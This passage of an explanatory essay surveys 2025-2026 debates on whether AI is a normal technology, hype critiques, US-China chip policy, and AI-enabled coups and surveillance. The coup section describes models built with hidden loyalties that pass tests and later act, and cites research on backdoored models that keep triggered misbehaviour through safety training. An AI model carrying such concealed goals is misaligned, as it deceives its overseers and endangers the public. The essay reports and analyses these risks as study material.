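Most of the measures Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, such as protecting whistleblowers and hiring technical experts into government, would help however AI develops. A few, such as encouraging open models, would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue these cautiously and change course if necessary, but changing course is difficult with open models because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. They refuse to base policy on probabilities of catastrophe, since there are no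 similar past events to calculate them from, yet recommending open models makes sense only if they think an uncontrollable superintelligence is fairly unlikely.

In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, asked whether AI was normal. He accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's account of jobs but thought that AI's ability to help with cyberattacks and biological weapons justified extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They agreed that the slow diffusion that protects jobs does not protect hospitals from hackers, because an attacker need not wait for firms to reorganise.

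Kapoor and Narayanan argued that restrictions would give governments only a few months before similar models became widely available, and that governments should use any such delay to strengthen hospitals, schools and power grids. They called chip export controls a modest measure but said they do little to keep dangerous abilities from spreading. The two sides therefore disagree less than their labels suggest. Restricting access for a few months is useful if somebody repairs the weak points in the meantime, but Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government has done little of that work.

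### The reply from the AI 2027 team

Scott Alexander, who had rewritten drafts of AI 2027, answered the essay at length. Narayanan and Kapoor discussed his reply in September 2025 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Alexander considered recursive self-improvement central and was surprised that they had barely mentioned it. They replied that an AI cannot get past outside obstacles, such as regulation and slow-moving institutions, by improving its own design.

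This answer covers only part of the AI 2027 story. OpenBrain builds Agent-4 and is also its main user, so the AI transforms research without any hospital or factory adopting it. Outside obstacles matter later, when the AI needs factories and political influence. In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement.

The two sides also disagreed about human limits. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander objected that there was no reason to expect evolution to have made people as good at forecasting as anything could be. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they meant people with tools, whose abilities improve as the tools do. This makes the prediction harder to test, since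 a person who copies a better AI's forecast would count as an equally good forecaster.

Others questioned whether a slow start means that AI will bring only ordinary change. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* mentions the possibility that an AI able to program at a superhuman level will also have general skills that let it learn other work quickly. *AI is not normal technology* makes the related objection that AI's effects may be gradual at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies. When Alexander's colleagues asked Narayanan and Kapoor to describe the world of 2027, the two said it would look much like 2025. They declined to write a scenario for later years because they think the outcome depends on choices people have yet to make.

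### What 2026 has settled

The economic part of Kapoor and Narayanan's argument has held up well. In their reply to Thompson, they cited average growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in "Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent..." (November 2026) that output per hour in American businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of its two-year range.

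Their view of AI research has held up poorly. In September 2025 they wrote that the AI community was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. METR (November 2026), in "Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026", estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research. People still direct that research, which fits another of their predictions, that automation would increase gradually instead of all at once.

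Narayanan and Kapoor had also expected AI to need slow experiments on people or organisations before it could add much to human knowledge. Mathematics needs no such experiments, and a computer can check a proof. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI (October 2026) described in "Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding". Altman's forecast of new insights in 2026 was right. The limits Narayanan and Kapoor described still apply to new drugs, which have to go through trials.

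The result on persuasion is less clear. Hackenburg et al. (June 2026), in "AI systems out-persuade expert humans", found that AI beat debate champions and raised nearly three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers. Narayanan and Kapoor had said in advance that giving to charity does not count as acting against one's own interests, so the study does not strictly refute them, but it does make their confidence about trained persuaders look misplaced.

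Mohamed El Louadi's *Humanity in the Age of AI*, a critique of AI 2027 and of Yudkowsky and Soares's book dated 30 November 2025, made the bolder claim that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement by a machine in the sixty years since Good's paper. Events have largely overtaken that claim. El Louadi concluded that fear of superintelligence mainly distracts people from surveillance and the concentration of computing power. He also contrasted the rise in annual research spending, from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, with the fall in yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

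That comparison is poor evidence of diminishing returns, because no model can score above 100% and gains must shrink as models approach it. The sixty years are weak evidence too, because Good's argument concerns machines that design AI better than people do, and for nearly all of that time no machine could write a useful program. El Louadi was right that humans had supplied the main breakthroughs up to 2025. But he attributed to AI 2027 the view that superintelligence will almost certainly destroy people or make them obsolete, and Lifland, for one, was much less sure of disaster.

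### The charge of hype

In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) uses statements and documents by AGI's promoters to develop a theory of how their promises last. Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints, but "deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some vague future date, so nobody can check it now and investors keep paying. He separates uncertainties about the technology, such as what AGI is and when it will arrive, from uncertainties about its effects on government, the economy and human survival. He argues that venture capitalists profit from both, because a vague promise appeals to many investors and its backers can revise it after a setback. He concludes that deep hype weakens democratic oversight by making private companies look like the natural guardians of the future.

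The theory fits very well with Hassabis's prediction about colonizing the galaxy, but much less well with dated forecasts, since anyone could check Altman's prediction for 2026, and the AI Futures Project has graded its own forecasts.

Emilio Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compared two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. He used critical discourse analysis, a method of studying how wording makes particular arrangements seem natural, and found four moves in both:

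1. The author distances himself from grand prophecy and then prophesies. Amodei criticises AI leaders who sound like prophets, then foresees doubled lifespans and the lasting triumph of democracy.
2. AI's arrival seems inevitable. Altman puts an "Intelligence Age" after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages.
3. The author admits risks, but they do not change the forecast.
4. The author's company seems necessary to the future he describes, while its commercial interests stay out of sight.

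Two rivals with different styles made the same moves, so Barkett concludes that their companies' position pushes them to write this way. Two essays are little evidence for that, and he accepts that imitation may explain part of the similarity. His evidence for the first move is also much stronger for Amodei than for Altman. From Altman he has one sentence, which admits that the story will not be entirely positive and illustrates the third move just as well.

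Zuckerberg's later essay, by contrast, lacks the fourth move, because he names Meta as the company mainly building personal superintelligence, criticises other laboratories and explains how he will charge for computing power. This fits Barkett's theory, which he limits to companies in the position of OpenAI and Anthropic. Barkett did not study whether readers believed the essays, and says he is not claiming that Altman and Amodei are wrong about AI.

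### What self-interest can explain

Critics of promises of AI abundance often address only the motive behind them. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* describes the future in the essay as mainly good for Meta. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* points out that advertising, which the essay leaves out, brought in $59.36 billion in a quarter and pays for Meta's computers. The timing was convenient too. Zuckerberg's 2025 letter came out hours before Meta reported its earnings, according to Windows Central's *Zuckerberg's latest AI pitch isn't about replacing you*. His 2026 essay came out a few days after a Meta model hacked another company, Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*.

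As with Aschenbrenner's fund, these facts are a reason to check what Altman wrote, but they do not show that it is false. If the head of an AI company would call superintelligence close whether or not it was, the statement is not evidence either way. A reader who put the chance at 20% beforehand should leave it there, not lower it to 5%. Altman stood to gain from people believing that AI would soon make discoveries, and AI did make them. Narayanan and Kapoor are writing a book about normal technology, but that is no reason to reject their figures on working hours.

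Lindsay applies the charge of hype to both hopes and fears about AI. He uses the idea of securitisation to argue that AI companies gain from safety rules that burden smaller rivals, and that defence contractors gain from warnings that China will win. He may well be right, but self-interest could explain both promises of paradise and warnings of apocalypse, so it cannot help anyone decide which to believe.

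His essay, published in November 2025 by Perry World House, which had commissioned essays on AGI with RAND, argues from selected texts and is not a systematic study. He quotes Altman, Aschenbrenner, AI 2027 and a book on AI that Henry Kissinger wrote with Eric Schmidt and others. He finds that Kissinger and his co-authors predict both order and chaos, and he invokes the rule in logic that anything follows from a contradiction. But that rule applies only when someone asserts and denies the same thing. AI could stabilise some relationships and upset others, just as nuclear weapons have made some wars less likely and others potentially far worse.

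Lindsay also put the chance of AGI appearing in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at "approximately zero". The White House had also become sceptical about imminent AGI, but Lindsay's claim was much stronger. By AGI he means a single system that exceeds human cognitive abilities in all areas. Nobody has built one, so events have not refuted him. His main reason is that computers do not care about anything and cannot make moral commitments. This is a serious argument against letting them decide when to go to war, but a weak one about what they will be able to do, since AI that cares about nothing has proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

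Suppose, hypothetically, that an official in 2025 gave AGI by 2041 a 1% chance, and that the progress of 2026 was ten times as likely if AGI was coming by then as if it was not. The odds would rise from 1:99 to 10:99, or about 9%. An official who began at one in a million would reach only one in 100,000, but starting there would have required extraordinary confidence in 2025 that AGI would not arrive by 2041, and Lindsay offered no argument strong enough to justify that confidence.

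His practical warnings do not depend on the estimate, because any of them could come true with the AI that armed forces already have. He expects armed forces to start wars because they overrate their AI, to buy machines with money they should spend on people, and to promote officers who can no longer think a problem through without a chatbot.

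## The race with China as a reason for policy, 2025 to 2026

By 2025 leading politicians in both American parties were saying that the United States was in an AI race with China, but they disagreed about what winning meant. Officials who expected AGI soon wanted to keep the best chips away from Chinese developers. Donald Trump's White House, where several advisers rejected the idea that AGI was imminent, wanted as much of the world as possible to run on American technology. It eventually allowed some chip sales to China.

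AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* compares preparing for a war fought with AI to a race for nuclear weapons, and trying to dominate the AI market to a race to secure oil. A government preparing for war will guard its chips and models closely, even from neutral countries that might pass them on, while a government that wants its companies to dominate the market will sell them abroad.

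Chip controls leave Chinese developers with less computing power now, but they also push them to buy from Chinese chipmakers, which improve as their orders grow. The lost computing power matters more if the contest ends within three years, but the stronger Chinese chip industry may matter more if it lasts for twenty. Officials who want America to win can therefore support opposite policies if they expect AGI at different times.

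### Two readings of DeepSeek

Joe Biden's senior officials were blunter about China in private than in public. Amadori and colleagues quote Axios reporters who said that in background conversations these officials described every move as a way to keep China from getting ahead in AI.

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, said R1 showed that the race was close and that Trump had been right to revoke an order that "hamstrung" American companies. He gave no example of a project that the order's reporting requirement had delayed.

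Supporters of chip controls saw R1 differently. In a debate reported by IT Brief UK, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund think tank quoted DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that the company's problem was bans on advanced chips and had never been money.

An example with invented figures shows why both sides could claim R1 as evidence. Suppose an American company has eight times as many chips as a Chinese rival, and the rival finds a way to get four times as much out of each chip. The American advantage falls from eightfold to twofold. If the American company then copies the method, its advantage returns to eightfold. DeepSeek had published a description of how it trained R1, so others could learn from it. R1 is good evidence that chip controls cannot stop Chinese companies from building strong models, but weak evidence that the controls make no difference.

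### Withholding chips and selling them

In late July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*. The plan aimed for global dominance through wide use of American technology. It called for fewer regulations, faster approval of data centres, pressure on states not to regulate AI, and more government purchases of AI, especially by the Pentagon. Sacks said that winning meant the world running on American technology instead of Chinese technology. Transformer reported that Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

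Chip policy changed direction several times. In spring 2025 the administration announced that it would drop Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which limited chip exports to much of the world, and introduce new controls aimed at China. It stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with earlier limits, and then let the sales resume. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reports that this angered national security experts in Washington. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, argued that America benefits when Chinese developers depend on its chips. By December the administration was prepared to let Nvidia sell China the much more powerful H200 under certain conditions.

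By contrast, a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 tightened export controls. Chinese companies had been using Nvidia chips that they could not import by renting them in overseas data centres. The rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster ("BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...", November 2026).

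The argument for selling the H200 does not easily justify this rule, because a Chinese company that rents American chips also pays American suppliers and stays dependent on them. The rule makes much more sense as an attempt to limit China's computing power, which had been Biden's aim. It could also have a large effect. "US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development" (The Business Times, November 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese company Moonshot expects to take a year or more between major releases, twice as long as now, if it loses all access to such data centres. Moonshot has an interest in making the rule look harmful, but supporters of chip controls would regard such a delay as a success.

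The same argument about China has also supported opposite policies within the United States. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI governance narratives* (2026) points out that people use it to demand free rein for American companies, but that it also encourages the government to review and license what those companies build, because it links AI to national security.

### The companies that promoted the race

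In April 2026, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had co-written the 2018 warning about race talk, published *When the Chips Are Down* with Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. The paper describes technology companies, investors and foundations as power brokers in American policy towards China. Lu presented their case in Transformer, using newspaper advertisements, company submissions, testimony to Congress, interviews, and the careers of people who moved between companies, think tanks and government.

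They describe two networks. Those who appear to have shaped official thinking under Biden included Eric Schmidt, CSET, RAND and Dario Amodei, and most of them wanted to deny China chips. Under Trump, access passed to people close to Andreessen Horowitz, Scale AI and the investor Peter Thiel. Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, another of Trump's senior AI appointees, had been a managing director at Scale AI. Jacob Helberg, who became an under secretary of state, had advised the head of Palantir, a military contractor, and had argued for a Manhattan Project for AGI as a member of the US-China commission.

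Many of those who promoted the race stood to gain from it. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The day after Trump's inauguration, Wang took out a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* telling him that America must win the "AI War". Six weeks later, *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Wang co-wrote, warned that an attempt to win could provoke sabotage. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Action Plan and linked every proposal to it, including looser copyright rules for training data.

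This evidence shows who made the argument and what they wanted from it. It is weaker on whether the argument changed any decision, since Trump may have appointed Krishnan and Sacks because of views he already held. The companies also wanted different policies, with Anthropic seeking tighter chip controls and Nvidia wanting to export. It therefore seems more accurate to say that several groups of companies used the same argument than that Silicon Valley persuaded Washington to adopt a policy. Lu also accepts that some of the people who make the argument believe it.

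The researchers have ties to one of the networks they describe. Hashim edits Transformer and Lu is a resident journalist at the Tarbell Center. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's main funder and also funds the Tarbell Center. The foundation has also funded CSET, RAND and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies, and it once gave OpenAI $30 million. Lu discloses these ties. The researchers name the foundation as part of the Biden-era network, although their ties might have led them to go easy on that network. A reader might still suspect that people whose funder fears an AI catastrophe are quick to see harm in a story about a race with China that justifies faster AI development.

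### China as an argument against regulation

Opponents of California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, argued in 2024 that it would help China. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their legislators and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill, but Lu's account does not show that this argument persuaded him. In 2025 the American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, ran television and Facebook advertisements about the AI race with China, and its head said that a patchwork of state laws would help China surge ahead.

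In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but it did not become law. Its supporters said that America would lose to China without it. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) found that lobbying on AI issues had grown by 265% in three years, and that software and services companies employed 30% of the lobbyists in 2025. These figures cover all AI issues and do not separate out lobbying about China.

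The most detailed reply comes from the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, who teaches at Peking University's School of Transnational Law. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the belief that countries must give up safety rules to win the race the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that it makes sense only if three assumptions hold:

1. The extra speed produces a lasting lead.
2. Safety rules slow developers down considerably.
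3. The lead adds more to national security than the missing rules take away.

He answers the first with figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He answers the second by saying that companies with good internal rules often develop products faster, and that environmental standards helped create the carmakers Tesla and BYD. Against the third, he argues that a country without safeguards gives its enemies tools for propaganda and biological weapons, and makes it more likely that somebody will release an AGI nobody can control. If every government reasons the same way, all of them end up less safe.

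The performance figures may have the same weakness as El Louadi's, since test scores bunch together near the maximum. A gap of a few months could also be decisive if it falls during an intelligence explosion. The comparison with cars is weak evidence of what AI safety tests would cost.

Abiri's first point is also a problem for his own remedy. If Chinese companies can match American models within months, an American safety rule protects people only until a similar model appears in China without the same safeguards. The rule would still make an American disaster less likely and give China something to copy, but most of the benefit depends on China having rules too.

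China regulates AI, although it has also relaxed its rules to help its companies. When Beijing issued its rules for generative AI in July 2023, it dropped a licensing requirement that had been in the draft but kept strict content controls, security assessments and the duty to register algorithms. An American politician who argues that any safety rule would help an unregulated China is therefore wrong to call China unregulated.

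### Whether China is racing to AGI

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He thinks the race to AGI is mainly between American companies. He calls the fiction dangerous because it might come true if enough people believe it.

China's published plans mostly support him. Its AI+ Initiative, the main statement of national strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through industry, raise growth and cope with an ageing population. In the five-year plan of March 2026, the government said only that it would "explore development paths" for general AI, and the Chinese term it used can also mean AI with many uses. China's economic planners have compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, much as Narayanan and Kapoor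 do. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, published in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that more than 30% of China's larger manufacturers already use AI.

A government can keep its real aims out of its published plans, so its use of computing power is better evidence of them. Lu reports no concerted attempt to pool China's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would need. Chinese companies also spend much less than American companies, which together are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. That comparison exaggerates the difference, since Zhipu is much smaller than Alibaba.

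In China, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a forum post about Chinese views on superintelligence. Amadori and colleagues also cite the Bank of China's announcement of 1 trillion yuan for AI, and a Reuters report that Beijing had told leading AI figures to avoid travelling to the United States.

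Chinese models are also very good. The Chinese commentary *From Technological Change to Global Governance* (Zhou Li, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, came fourth among 189 models tested by the firm Artificial Analysis. American companies have since released stronger models. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* records in its literature review the common criticism that the race narrative exaggerates what Chinese AI can do. Kimi K3's result undermines that criticism, but not the criticism that the narrative misdescribes what China's government wants.

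The evidence on China's aims is harder to interpret partly because the American government has no central AGI project either. If the lack of such a project shows that China is not racing, it shows the same about the United States, where the companies are racing. The fairest comparison is between Chinese and American companies, which differ mainly in money and chips.

The second is that Chinese restraint may partly result from American policy. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Lu that it would make little sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on more computing power when they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If she is right, they might bet more heavily on it once they could buy the chips. This would weaken the argument that America can relax its controls because China is not racing.

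China's government treats AI as important to the economy and the armed forces but, as far as outsiders can tell, has not made AGI an overriding goal. Several Chinese companies are pursuing AGI, though with fewer resources than their American rivals.

### The *Qiushi* essay

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published Qing Yuan's *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*. Qing wrote that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion AI might develop unexpected goals and could even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

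Thorbecke (2026) reported in October, in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, that the Chinese government had already published a safety framework warning that AI's progress might start to accelerate itself. Good's "intelligence explosion" had now also reached a journal that party officials read. The English wording makes this look more certain than it is, because some Chinese readers take the phrase to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence.

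Qing did not call for AI development to slow down, and the passage on survival is a small part of the essay. Much of the rest concerns deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, autonomous weapons, and the gap between rich and poor countries. Qing also blamed "individual countries", plainly meaning the United States, for damaging trust through repeated export controls. The essay may express only the journal's view.

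Both sides of the American debate can cite the essay. Those who want an agreement can say that China's ruling party now takes loss of control seriously, while those who want to race can reply that a party which expects an intelligence explosion has a new reason to reach it first. China's spending on computing power over the next year or two should be better evidence of which side is right than the essay is.

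### The best case for racing

Mark Kennedy, a former congressman who directs a centre for strategic competition, makes the usual argument for racing China in *AI Diplomacy in a Divided World* (2025). He says that Chinese law forces companies to share sensitive data with the state, and that China merges civilian and military technology to build up its forces. He supports restricting China's access to chips and computing power.

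The strongest version of the case for racing holds even if China is not racing yet, because its capable laboratories are only months behind and its leaders could decide to race at short notice. If America slowed down first and China then sped up, America might not recover its lead. Aschenbrenner argued that a dictatorship with superintelligence might then last forever, while an American lead would give time for safety and allow negotiation from strength. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* notes that people who favour racing usually add that China would race whatever America did, so diplomacy would achieve nothing.

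### Defeat, war and loss of control

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a race exposes the United States to three dangers. The first is that it might lose. A country that starts a race because the winner will dominate also makes the consequences of coming second worse.

The second is war, because a race would speed up military AI and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. Some nuclear powers might even let machines make launch decisions. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so two governments could both expect to win the same war. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would attack now, since most leaders would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, but they think a visible intelligence explosion could change that. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's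 advanced chips. Rhodium Group's *The real stakes of the AI race* warns that China may look for leverage there if American controls leave it few other options.

The third danger is that nobody stays in control. Developers who are racing have less time for safety research and more reason to keep secrets, and their governments find it harder to cooperate. If several projects are close to superintelligence, the least careful one may determine the outcome for everyone.

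Rendall and colleagues also answer Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead would make people safer. His plan works only if China does not attack before America finishes, if America can then persuade or disarm China without unacceptable losses, and if America's leaders choose to use their lead to improve safety. They think the Trump administration has shown little interest in using a lead that way. That is a strong objection to racing under this administration, but a future president might behave differently.

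Their account of China is more cautious than Ó hÉigeartaigh's. They say China does not appear to be racing, at least in public, and that America's sale of H200s suggests it has not raced consistently either. But China might start if the race narrative takes hold. The best evidence for this is an anecdote involving Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, who was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. One Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures.

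### What each side must assume

Much depends on how strongly America's choice influences China's. The table gives invented figures for the harm to the United States in each case, where 100 is the worst.

| | China races | China holds back |
|---|---|---|
| America races | 60 | 20 |
| America holds back | 100 | 10 |

Suppose the harm is 100 if only China races, 60 if both countries race, 20 if only America races, and 10 if neither does. If there is a 90% chance that China races whatever America does, the expected harm is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 10 = 91 if America holds back and 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 20 = 56 if it races, so America should race. Now suppose the chance that China races is still 90% if America races, but only 20% if America holds back. The expected harm of racing is still 56, but the expected harm of holding back falls to 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 10 = 28, so America should hold back. With these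 figures, racing is better only if the chance that China would race against a restrained America is above about 51%.

The answer also depends on how dangerous a shared race would be. If it would probably end in nuclear war or in AI that nobody controls, its harm might be 95 instead of 60. Racing would then be better only if that chance were above about 86%.

Supporters of racing have to assume that China would very probably race anyway, or that a race is much less dangerous than Chinese dominance. They also have to assume that America can keep its lead long enough to use it. Opponents have to assume that China would respond to restraint, and that America would notice in time if China did not. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether anyone could verify a ban on superintelligence. They also expect better algorithms eventually to make superintelligence possible on widely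 available computers, so even a successful agreement might only delay it.

They recommend some steps that would help in either case. The United States could share methods for keeping AI under control, as it told the Soviet Union during the Cold War about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Neither country benefits if the other loses control of a superintelligence. Sharing works best for methods that make AI safer without making it much more capable, but many methods make it both safer and more capable.

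*Working Together to Build a Just and Reasonable Global AI Governance System* (2026), published in *Qiushi*, also proposes cooperating first on less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule on remote access to chips took effect. Trump said the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. China's short account adds little detail.

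## Scenarios of seized power and the dispute over military use of AI, 2025 to 2026

Keeping people involved in military decisions may prevent an accidental war. It also limits what leaders can do to their own citizens, because people can refuse orders. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow to seize power, but officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Rulers also need police, censors and clerks, any of whom may stall, leak information or resign.

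Officers who refuse an order often fail to stop it, but their refusal delays the ruler and leaves the ruler unsure whether the next commander will obey. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian would not lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, so China's leaders jailed him and used other commanders. AI that simply obeys its operator would remove that uncertainty. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI and Harvard, imagines a data centre full of AI tax inspectors that go after a government's opponents and never leak, blow the whistle or resign.

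### Three routes to a coup

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought worked this fear into scenarios in April 2025. In *AI-enabled coups*, they argue that once AI surpasses people at most tasks, a small group or even one person could seize power in an established democracy. They describe three routes:

1. A head of state or a general replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to that leader instead of to the law.
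2. The leaders of an AI project build hidden loyalties into their systems. Military robots might pass every security test and then carry out a coup after the army has deployed them.
3. A few officials or executives have exclusive access to AI that far surpasses people at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, and they use it to gain power step by step.

In Filan's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson begins his account of the paper by describing how people stage coups without AI. The more people a plot needs, the harder it is to keep secret. Suppose, for illustration, that a plot needs 1,000 people and each has a 1% chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody does is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If AI cuts the number of people to ten, the chance is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Real plotters influence one another, and frightened officers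 may all keep quiet, so the first figure exaggerates how well large numbers protect a country.

Davidson and his co-authors want AI companies to write and enforce rules against helping with a coup, check their models for hidden loyalties, and give several independent groups access to their best systems. They also want governments to set principles for their own use of advanced AI, supervise the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. With several suppliers, robots from one company might still defend the government if another company's robots turned against it.

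Some evidence supports the second route. In January 2024 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere reported that they had trained models to misbehave when a particular trigger appeared, and that standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. A developer could therefore hide a simple instruction in a model, but it would be much harder to hide a loyalty that survives years of testing and guides the model's actions in a crisis. The first route depends on armies and ministries handing over most of their work to machines, which none has done yet.

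A reader of *AI-enabled coups* objected that the paper separates human coups too sharply from takeovers by AI. People who use AI to seize power have to trust it with weapons and secrets when they have the fewest human staff to supervise it. If the AI has aims of its own, the plotters may have seized power for the AI rather than for themselves, which would give even an ambitious general a selfish reason to hesitate.

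### Surveillance in China

In Xinjiang, where most of China's Uyghurs live, the police use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a system that combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits and flags people for investigation. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the police's phone app in 2019 and found that it treated high electricity use or avoiding the front door as suspicious. Documents leaked to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists show that in one week of June 2017 the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang. Officials sent 15,683 of them, or 64%, to camps for "education and training" and put another 706 in criminal detention.

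The software made it possible to pick out thousands of people in a week, but officials still had to question them and guards had to run the camps. The system did not need advanced AI, since much of it was a database with rules for raising an alert.

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) also studied the rest of China. They asked whether protests lead local governments to buy facial recognition, whether the technology then reduces protests, and whether the purchases help the companies that sell it. They found 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020 in a database of news reports and matched them with nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*.

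Local governments bought significantly more facial recognition technology and high-resolution cameras in the quarter after unrest. Places that expect trouble might both buy more cameras and have more police, so a simple comparison of protests before and after a purchase could mislead. The economists therefore looked at the effect of good weather, which makes protests more common. This effect was weaker in places that had already bought more of the technology.

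The companies also gained. MIT's *How an "AI-tocracy" emerges* reports that firms produced about 49% more software products in the two years after winning a facial-recognition contract than before it. They developed products for both private customers and the government, and became more likely to export. Because the 49% is a before-and-after comparison, it may include some growth that would have happened anyway.

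The weakest part of the evidence is the measure of unrest, because news reports miss protests that censors conceal. If officials who bought cameras also became better at censorship, unrest would appear to fall more than it did, and the weather comparison does not solve this problem. The study shows that facial recognition helps the police discourage protests, but it does not show that a ruler can do without the police.

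### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Other governments have used similar tools more recently. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in March 2025 that Iran was using drones and facial recognition to find women who broke its headscarf law. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had banned a user, apparently linked to the Chinese government, who had asked ChatGPT to help plan a system for tracking Uyghurs' travel bookings. OpenAI did not know whether anyone had built the system. In February 2026 the company described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had used ChatGPT to keep records of a campaign to intimidate critics abroad, which involved hundreds of human operators.

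Elected governments have also let police and immigration agents use technology that can identify protesters. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament banned the Budapest Pride march and let the police use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Very large crowds marched in June anyway, and the police fined no one for attending. American immigration agents have used Mobile Fortify, a facial recognition phone app, since 2025, and the Department of Homeland Security listed it in an inventory of its AI systems in January 2026. Agents can use the same technology to enforce immigration law or to identify people protesting against them.

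In all these cases AI made it easier to find people, but none shows AI replacing the people who make the arrests. They therefore support the fear of better surveillance much more than they support the coup scenarios.

### Amodei's limits on democracies

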